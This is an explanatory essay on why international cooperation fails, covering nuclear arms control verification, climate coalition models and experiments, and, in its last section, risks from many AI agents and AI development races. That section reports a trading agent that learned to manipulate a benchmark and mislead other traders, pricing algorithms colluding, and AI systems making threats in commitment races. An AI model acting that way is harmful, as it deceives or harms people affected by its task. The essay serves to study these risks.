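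Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war if the inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. This conclusion is hard to test, and it assumes that American leaders who already wanted to remove him would have left him in power if inspectors had found no violations.

The trade-off also helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or land forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its military stocks had run down, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise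 to defend it against Germany. The naval limits held until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes at home.

### From the Baruch Plan to the INF Treaty

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

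The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Both plans also aimed to eliminate all nuclear weapons, the point at which a few hidden bombs give the greatest advantage and the required detection rate is highest.

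Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew ten lessons from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which they wrote partly with AI in mind. According to a summary in Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, they found that governments may seriously consider radical proposals after a great shock, but support for them is often opportunistic and can fade. Secrecy gave influence to the people who controlled information. Technical experts could make policy more cooperative, provided they understood the politics. Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious than the 2020 paper might suggest. They leave open whether anyone can overcome the strategic obstacles to international control, and they think cooperation may require countries to take substantial risks.

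Later negotiators sought more modest limits and had more success. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count a country's missile silos without its permission.

Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed in the 1980s. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

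The second round produced a narrower scheme that gave inspectors access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections to inspection were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting the country. In December 1987 the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles of this range.

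Vaynman adds a political explanation. A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to negotiate, but one that becomes unsure may take the risk if it can carry out inspections. By 1987 the Americans were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really wanted to cooperate, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying how far scandal and election losses had weakened Ronald Reagan. The two explanations are compatible, since doubt made the governments willing to negotiate and the new inspection scheme made it safe to do so.

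These agreements also served narrower interests. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and military advantage together in negotiating the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Cooperation during the Cold War was therefore possible partly because the two main parties could agree on terms that suited them both. A negotiation among three powers of unequal strength lacks that advantage.

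### The end of New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in 2010. It allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 1,550 strategic warheads ready for use on them. Each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further.

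Russia suspended its participation three years before the treaty expired, in an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. It still kept to the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. This fits the formula reasonably well. When both sides have thousands of warheads, a few more are worth little, so even weak monitoring may be enough. But Russia may also not have wanted to pay for more deployed weapons, in which case the treaty didn't restrain it.

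In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently gave no reply before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. That day Trump called the treaty badly negotiated, alleged gross violations and said he wanted a new one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Treaty’s End Jolts Arms Control Debate* (2026). For the first time in decades, the United States and Russia had no binding limits on their arsenals and no talks about new ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026).

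The United States wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months later there was still no dialogue, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). By October Russia was calling for urgent talks, but it wanted them to cover the British and French arsenals too. France plans to enlarge its arsenal and announced in March that it would stop publishing the arsenal's size, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

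On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full, contains no limits, deadlines or means of verification. Similar statements have achieved little. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council said the same about nuclear war in January 2022, and their nuclear dialogue has run since 2010 without measurable results on arms control, Portal Obronny notes.

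Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reports that a day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports that Yuri Ushakov, a Kremlin aide, said on 26 November that no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, though diplomats could arrange them. Russia, the United States and China are all still upgrading and expanding their arsenals, according to The Straits Times' *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race*.

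The governments' disagreement about whom a treaty should cover explains this outcome better than poor detection does. Russia had offered to keep the limits for a year, and the United States could have accepted and kept monitoring by satellite, much as it had since inspections stopped. But China may have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to a Pentagon projection cited in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). An American government that expects to face two large rivals has some reason to reject a cap designed for one.

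### Which failures could better cooperation repair?

Improving communication is the most promising repair, because no nuclear power wants a war to start by mistake. The United States and Russia warn each other before certain missile launches, and so do China and Russia, but China and the United States have no such agreement. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* considers a three-way agreement one of the more feasible next steps. China has rejected calls for new commitments of this kind, but it voluntarily warned the United States and others before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The United States and Russia also run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. On 11 September 2001, these centres helped reassure the Kremlin that American forces had not gone on alert against Russia. China could set up its own centre without revealing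 how many warheads it has or where they are.

Better understanding of Saddam Hussein would have helped in Iraq, but it would not have been enough. Some American intelligence analysts suspected that he was protecting himself as well as any weapons, while senior officials interpreted his conduct differently. Even if the American government had fully understood his fear, it would still have needed to know whether he had weapons, and he would still have had reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces.

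Some commitment problems have technical solutions. The INF sensor made a promise believable by revealing one fact and hiding others, and AI might help build more tools like it. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Each side would have to trust that the other could not infiltrate the inspector's staff, and the CIA's conduct in Iraq makes that trust harder to establish. The tools that worked in the Cold War were specific to particular weapons, and weapons specialists and intelligence agencies built them. This history is weak support for the idea that cooperative skills learned on smaller problems carry over to global ones.

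Institutions can lengthen a government's time horizon, but only if politicians keep funding them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that funding cuts at the State Department, the nuclear non-proliferation office and the office that oversees American intelligence have reduced the United States' capacity to carry out a new agreement. A new leader can also end a policy that must last decades for a treaty to work. This lowers d in the formula, and at d = 0.7, a treaty that could survive with an 11% chance of detecting cheating needs a 43% chance. Political upheaval can also help arms control, as in Vaynman's account of 1987.

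Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire but still signed the INF Treaty with it, which is evidence against so strong a claim. Enemies can share an interest in spending less on weapons or avoiding an accidental war. But Trachtenberg is right that a shared interest does not determine what the terms should be.

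China's position shows how hard it can be to agree on nuclear limits. China says that the United States and Russia should substantially cut their much larger arsenals before it accepts limits. A freeze at current numbers would leave China with about a sixth of the American stockpile, while equality at China's level would require the United States and Russia to give up more than four-fifths of theirs. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it needs enough weapons to survive an attack that it can still retaliate. Sharing detailed information about its small force would help an enemy target it. Less revealing inspections could reduce this danger, but the three governments would still have to agree on a ratio of warheads.

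The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China is unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loads every launcher it has. The European Council on Foreign Relations therefore suggests that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily promise to stay below that number. China might accept this, but the promise would do little to slow its build-up.

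## Why is cooperation on climate change hard to sustain?

A climate treaty needs many more members than a nuclear arms treaty, which can work with two or three, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. Cutting emissions is therefore much like paying into the pot in the public goods game, and every country is tempted to benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

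### Why only three countries join

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett used two models to examine treaties that no outside power can enforce. Both implied that such treaties can do little to improve matters.

Suppose each of N identical countries gains b for every unit of emissions that any country cuts. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before. A country acting alone cuts b units, because the next unit would cost it more than b. A coalition of k countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member cuts kb units.

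If one member leaves, it cuts b instead of kb and saves (k² − 1)b²/2. But it also loses some of the benefit of the treaty. Its own cuts fall by (k − 1)b. Each of the k − 1 remaining members also cuts b less, because the coalition now has one country fewer to consider. Total cuts therefore fall by 2(k − 1)b, which costs the leaver 2(k − 1)b². Staying is at least as good as leaving if

(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1)

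Dividing both sides by k − 1 gives (k + 1)/2 ≤ 2, so k can be at most 3. The table shows both sides in units of b².

| Members | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Stay |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Leave |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Leave |
| 100 | 4,999.5 | 198 | Leave |

Economists call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Without extra incentives, a stable coalition typically has two or three members, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026).

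If 100 countries cooperated fully, their combined payoff would be 490,050b² higher than if each acted alone. A coalition of three raises it by 588b², about 0.12% as much. Each member gains 2b², while each of the 97 outsiders gains 6b² without doing anything extra.

In this model, the harm from emissions, b, does not affect the size of the coalition, so larger stakes do not help hold it together. As Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation*, greater harm raises the benefit and the cost of taking part in the same proportion.

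The coalition size of three depends on the exact form of the costs and benefits, and real environmental treaties have 25 members on average, according to Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Emissions are also far more concentrated than the model assumes, with the G20 economies producing about three-quarters of them. If the model had ten equal countries instead of a hundred, a coalition of three would capture about 12% of the possible gain. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a different model and finds that even three countries can't sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can on others.

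### What could hold more countries together

The simple model treats joining as a single decision, but governments deal with each other for decades. Harstad shows that, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a threat to stop cooperating permanently can sustain full cooperation if governments give the next period's payoff at least half the weight of the current one. But the threat is hard to believe, because if one country out of a hundred left, the other 99 would lose a great deal by giving up cooperation, and the leaver knows it. Barrett's second model, a repeated game that allowed only punishments the others would not later want to call off, also gave pessimistic results.

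Cooperation is somewhat easier to sustain when countries anticipate how others will react if they leave. If one country leaves a coalition of five, the remaining four are unstable and another will leave, which reduces the coalition to three. A member that expects this will stay, so a coalition of five can hold together. By the same reasoning, coalitions of eight and some larger sizes can too.

Another remedy is to penalize countries that stay outside the treaty. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", whose members agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations, a small tariff could support a large club. The hundred-country example suggests that the penalty needed depends heavily on how much each member has to cut. Suppose the other countries would keep their cuts the same if one left. Keeping everyone in then takes a penalty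 of at least 4,900.5b² if each member has to cut 100b, as full cooperation requires, but only 40.5b² if each has to cut 10b. The modest treaty achieves about 17% of the possible gain with less than 1% of the penalty.

Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat less believable. Harstad still considers market access one of the few incentives that governments can realistically use. The European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods from 2026, is a milder version of the idea. It depends on the carbon emitted in making a product rather than on whether the exporting country belongs to a climate club.

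Side payments can bring in countries that would otherwise lose from a treaty, and may be essential when countries differ greatly in what they would gain. But a country that expects payment for joining later has less reason to commit now, and governments rarely have the money or the political support for large transfers. In experiments in ten major emitting countries, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger found that countries seeking money or technology gained public support abroad for such transfers only when they also made ambitious unconditional pledges.

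Cheaper technology increases how much each country cuts emissions on its own, although it does not enlarge the stable coalition in the simple model. Once a solar farm costs less than a coal plant, a government can choose the solar farm without caring about the climate. The UN Secretary-General referred to this trend in *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy* (Guterres, 2025).

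Negotiations can discourage countries from investing in clean energy. A country with many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so other countries will press it to accept a tighter limit. A government that foresees this will build fewer. Harstad finds that frequent short agreements make the problem worse and can leave countries worse off than having no treaty. Long agreements give governments time to benefit from what they build, though nobody knows what the right limits will be in thirty years.

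### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. If losing that trade costs a country more than it gains by free-riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to join too. This turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as Barrett and Dannenberg explain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

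The Montreal Protocol also dealt with an easier problem than climate change. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could sell substitutes. The United States expected that cutting its own CFC use would prevent enough skin cancer to be worthwhile even if no other country acted. Poorer countries received money to cover their compliance costs.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had none of these advantages. It bound about three dozen industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels in the first period. China and India had no binding limits, and the United States signed but never ratified. Canada found its target costly and withdrew in 2011. Neither the United States nor Canada faced a trade penalty. Copying Montreal would have been difficult. Nearly every traded product takes fossil fuel to make or move, so a ban would have cost everyone far more than a ban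 on CFCs.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own pledge, and the pledges are not legally binding. Harstad models this as a bargain in which each country gives the other countries' benefits a weight w, between 0 and 1, because a more generous pledge makes the others more likely to stay. The largest stable coalition then has 1 + 2/w members, which is three if w is 1 and 21 if w is 0.1.

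With 100 countries, a weight of about 0.02 is low enough to keep them all in. Each then cuts about 3b, the same as each member of the three-country coalition. Because 100 countries make that cut instead of three, the total gain is about 33 times as large, but it is still only 4% of what full cooperation would bring. Paris therefore looks like a sensible response to Kyoto's failure, but the same result explains why it falls so far short.

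### Experiments with a dangerous threshold

Some of the damage from climate change may come suddenly, for example if an ice sheet starts an unstoppable collapse. In principle, fear of crossing such a threshold could push countries to cut emissions, as a trade penalty would. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 30 groups of six students. Each student received €40 and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the group reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, all six lost their remaining money with a probability they knew in advance.

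| Chance of losing everything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

A student who contributes a fair share keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each student keeps an average of €4 at a 90% risk and €36 at a 10% risk, so the failures at 10% were reasonable. At 90%, contributing was clearly better for anyone who trusted the others to pay their share, but half the groups still narrowly failed. The game has since become a common test of cooperation for both people and AI agents.

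Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost about €15. Unlike negotiators, the students could not talk to each other, but they could announce a group target and make nonbinding individual pledges before they contributed. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In both groups that failed, one person contributed far less than promised.

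In other groups the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel chose it afterwards. All 20 of these groups suffered the loss. In the version where only the threshold was uncertain, the students pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but bought only 7.7.

Cooperation is harder when the threshold is uncertain because each chip is worth less to its buyer. When a group is one chip short of a known threshold, that chip saves its buyer €15. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays, the buyer gets €0.20 for €1. Cooperation should therefore be possible only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips (15 divided by 0.95).

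Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of ten groups contributed enough to be certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided the loss. A slightly better forecast can therefore make a large difference, but only when uncertainty is already close to the level at which cooperation breaks down. Halving the width of the range from 100 chips to 50 would still leave it far too wide for cooperation.

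A larger experiment complicates this result. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds. Uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly reduce contributions when the average threshold required half of a group's money, but it did when the average was three-quarters. People may cooperate despite an uncertain threshold if avoiding it is fairly cheap.

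In some ways, cooperation is easier in these games than in climate politics. The players all start with the same money and face the same loss, and none of them has to win an election. The 1.5°C and 2°C targets are also not known physical thresholds. Much climate damage grows gradually, so a government that narrowly misses a target can still tell itself that it has avoided disaster.

### The position in 2026

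The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported in October 2026 that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C by 2100. Warming would reach 2.6°C if governments carried out their pledges and continued with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. In the report's best case, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The best case would require emissions to fall 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, while current pledges would cut them by 11–15%, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

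The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, while nearly every other country remains a member. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered (NDTV, *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, 2026).

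The damage is already serious for low-lying islands. Another 5–10 centimetres of sea-level rise is expected by 2050 and would double flooding across the Indian Ocean and tropical Pacific, according to a UN report described in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*.

Estimates of the financial cost of climate change vary widely. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the future damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, or between $120 and $340 depending mainly on how much weight it gave to later generations. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so each year's emissions would do roughly $7.6 trillion of damage, with a range of $4.8 trillion to $13.6 trillion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body, concluded in 2022 that studies of global damage disagreed too much to give a single reliable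 range. Even so, Dafoe and colleagues' "trillions of dollars" seems a fair description of the problem.

### Is free-riding the right diagnosis?

In the 2020 paper "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma", the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that the main conflict over climate policy is inside countries, between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reasoned, governments would make their policies depend on what other countries do, and would do little without a treaty to restrain free-riders. They found neither pattern. For example, the European Union ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, after the United States had rejected it.

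Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) disputed this argument in *Comment*. The hundred-country model shows one weakness in it. In the model, each country outside a coalition cuts b whatever the others do, so it acts without a treaty and does not respond to its neighbours' policies. But it is still free-riding, because full cooperation would require it to cut 100b. Evidence that governments act alone therefore cannot rule out free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The main complaint, given in the title, is fair, because a theory that fits both action and inaction needs some other test, such as whether governments do less when their country gets a smaller share of the benefit.

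The two explanations can both be true. In the model, b is what a government gains by cutting emissions, which depends largely on domestic politics. A government that depends on coal regions may see no gain, even if most of its citizens would benefit. The American withdrawal fits this account better than it fits free-riding, because a free-rider wants other countries to solve the problem, while President Trump has called climate change a hoax.

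Domestic climate policy is also effective where governments adopt it. UNEP's review of more than 220 policy evaluations found that carbon taxes and emissions trading cut emissions by 5–13% in various sectors, according to El Balad's *خفض الانبعاثات بنسبة 45% بحلول 2035 ضروري للعودة إلى مسار 1.5 درجة* (2026).

### How much could better cooperation achieve?

UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming under current policies, which is 1.3°C above the 1.5°C goal. Governments could close roughly 0.2°C of that gap by keeping the pledges they have already made, and roughly another 0.5°C by meeting their net-zero targets. The remaining 0.6°C or so requires cuts they have not promised.

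Better understanding and communication would probably do little to close this gap. The countries in the coalition model know everything about each other and still form a coalition of only three members. In the experiments, communication worked well when the threshold was known, but when it was uncertain, players used their pledges to encourage others and then bought fewer chips themselves. In another climate game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that messages between players improved results but did not change how the real free-riders behaved.

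Better institutions could limit warming further. A climate club that persuaded the United States to rejoin the Paris Agreement and keep its old pledge might avoid about 0.1°C of warming. One that made the large emitters meet their net-zero targets could avoid several times as much. AI simulations of climate negotiations might help governments design such a club, for instance by finding the lowest tariff that would keep its members in. But economists have studied trade penalties for climate treaties since the 1990s, and the Montreal Protocol used them before that. Governments have been slow to adopt them for carbon mainly because tariffs raise prices at home and invite retaliation, and a better design can only partly reduce those problems.

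## How could such dilemmas become a risk from AI?

So far AI has come up mainly as a possible remedy for failures of arms control and climate policy. There is more reason to treat cooperation problems as AI safety problems if AI makes them worse. Governments may hand decisions to AI systems, AI agents with different owners may clash or collude, and the companies and states that build AI may neglect safety as they race one another.

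### Aligned advisers to rival states

Suppose two rival states must each decide, once and in secret, whether to build a new missile, with the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0). Each government consults an AI adviser that predicts well and pursues only its government's goals. Building gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does, so both advisers recommend it, and each state gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if neither built.

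Neither adviser has a fault that an engineer could fix. Yet the advice may leave both states worse off than they would have been without it. If each leader, acting on habit or instinct, held back half the time, the four possible outcomes would be equally likely and each state would get 2.25 on average. It is unclear whether real governments would show that much restraint without the advice.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that alignment is not enough to prevent disaster, because even capable agents that serve their principals faithfully and have very similar goals can together produce one. They add that agents can do less to help when their principals are badly at odds. In the missile example, the dilemma comes from the two states, and AI only removes some of the hesitation that had softened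 it.

Software could also offer a way out of the dilemma, because two programs can in principle read each other's code. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a program that cooperates if its counterpart's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both states use it, each gets 3. If one state switches to any other program, its counterpart defects and the switching state gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. But each state would have to prove that the program it disclosed actually controls its missile factory.

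### Many agents with different owners

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for all of them. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing as well as war. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

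Researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The first pulled over to the right for emergency vehicles and the second to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Their example of conflict is a trading agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark because the manipulation raised its profits, even though it misled other traders about the market. Their example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In markets with two sellers, adoption raised profit margins by 28%.

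Miscoordination is probably the least worrying of these in the long run. Agents that share a goal have no reason to lie to each other, so better communication should help them. The driving experiment also used models that are now several generations old. But conflict and collusion arise from the agents' aims, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

The survey also lists seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Three of them, private information, fast feedback and commitment, have the clearest links to war. The other four could also matter on a large scale. These are network effects, competitive selection of bad traits, goals that emerge only in groups, and security weaknesses.

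Private information can prevent a bargain between AI negotiators for the same reason it prevents one between governments. A state with a secret weapon still has reason to hide it, even if its negotiator is very intelligent. Hammond and colleagues therefore doubt that general progress in AI will solve this problem by default.

Fast feedback contributed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research found that trading algorithms made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not start it. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast, but two hostile armies with automated defences would have no shared authority to halt an escalation.

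Commitment devices are useful for deterrence because they make threats believable. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled its leaders. A threat is more convincing when nobody can overrule the machine that carries it out, but then nobody can stop the machine from acting on a false alarm. Keeping a person in charge may not prevent such mistakes. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

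### Bargaining and threats between advanced AI systems

Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published his agenda in January 2020, before Dafoe and colleagues' paper. It covers AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton wants to prevent such systems, or people assisted by them, from destroying value through war, coercion or long-lasting social dilemmas. He expects three changes to matter most: AI systems may be better than people at binding themselves to commitments, at modifying themselves or building successors, and at predicting one another.

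One danger is a commitment race, which can arise when two agents want the same prize and each can bind itself to carry out a threat unless the other gives way. Clifton models this as a game of Chicken.

| | B holds back | B commits to a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A commits to a threat** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each agent wants to commit first, because the other should then give way. If neither can see whether the other has committed, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits with a probability of one-tenth, and both carry out their threats one time in a hundred. That risk may be tolerable in one dispute, but not across a hundred disputes with catastrophic losses. Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent threatens to act only if the other rejects a particular division of the prize. This works only if both agents have similar ideas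 of a fair division.

Another proposal is to simulate a war instead of fighting it. In the earlier example, A and B disputed territory worth 100, A had a 60% chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both trusted a simulator that gave A the territory 60% of the time, they could expect 60 and 40 instead of 50 and 30. But if A lost the simulated war, it would still expect 50 from a real one and nothing from accepting the result. The simulator therefore resolves the disagreement over who would win but not the commitment problem.

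Clifton also discusses "surrogate goals", which would make threats less harmful. An agent would act as though it cared about something of no real value, such as preserving a worthless object. If the agent made that object slightly easier to threaten than the real interests of the agent's owner, a blackmailer would target the object, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. The agent would have to convince the blackmailer that it cared enough about the object to be exploited.

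*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) argues that successful alignment would not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems. The reasoning is the same as in the missile example, but the stakes could be higher because the agents would be more powerful. Most of Clifton's proposals are theoretical, and he warns that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more effective and more likely.

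### How a race erodes safety

AI could also cause a cooperation problem before anyone deploys it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to be first to build a very powerful AI. The model gives each team a random capability between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

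Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. A weak team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small, but usually not when µ is large.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If they choose the same level of safety, s, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning rather than losing is worth s to the team, so it gains about 0.01 × s. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss whenever s is above 0.5, so both teams settle at 0.5, which leaves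 an even chance of disaster.

With n teams that know nothing about capabilities, the same calculation gives

s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster, whereas two teams with half as much enmity would choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

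Their finding on information is more surprising. The table shows the risk of disaster with two teams.

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When both teams know both capabilities, a small lead is dangerous because the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its rival could overtake it only by abandoning safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. If µ is also 1, the average lead is one-third, so the average risk is two-thirds.

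People seem to react to a rival's lead in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of the race ending after each further round. Falling behind led players to take risks.

The 2013 model does not show that secrecy makes AI safer in general, because its teams choose once and cannot negotiate, so they have no promises to check. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep holding back. The two results are compatible. Learning that a rival is close behind can encourage recklessness, but a firm that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rival has done the same.

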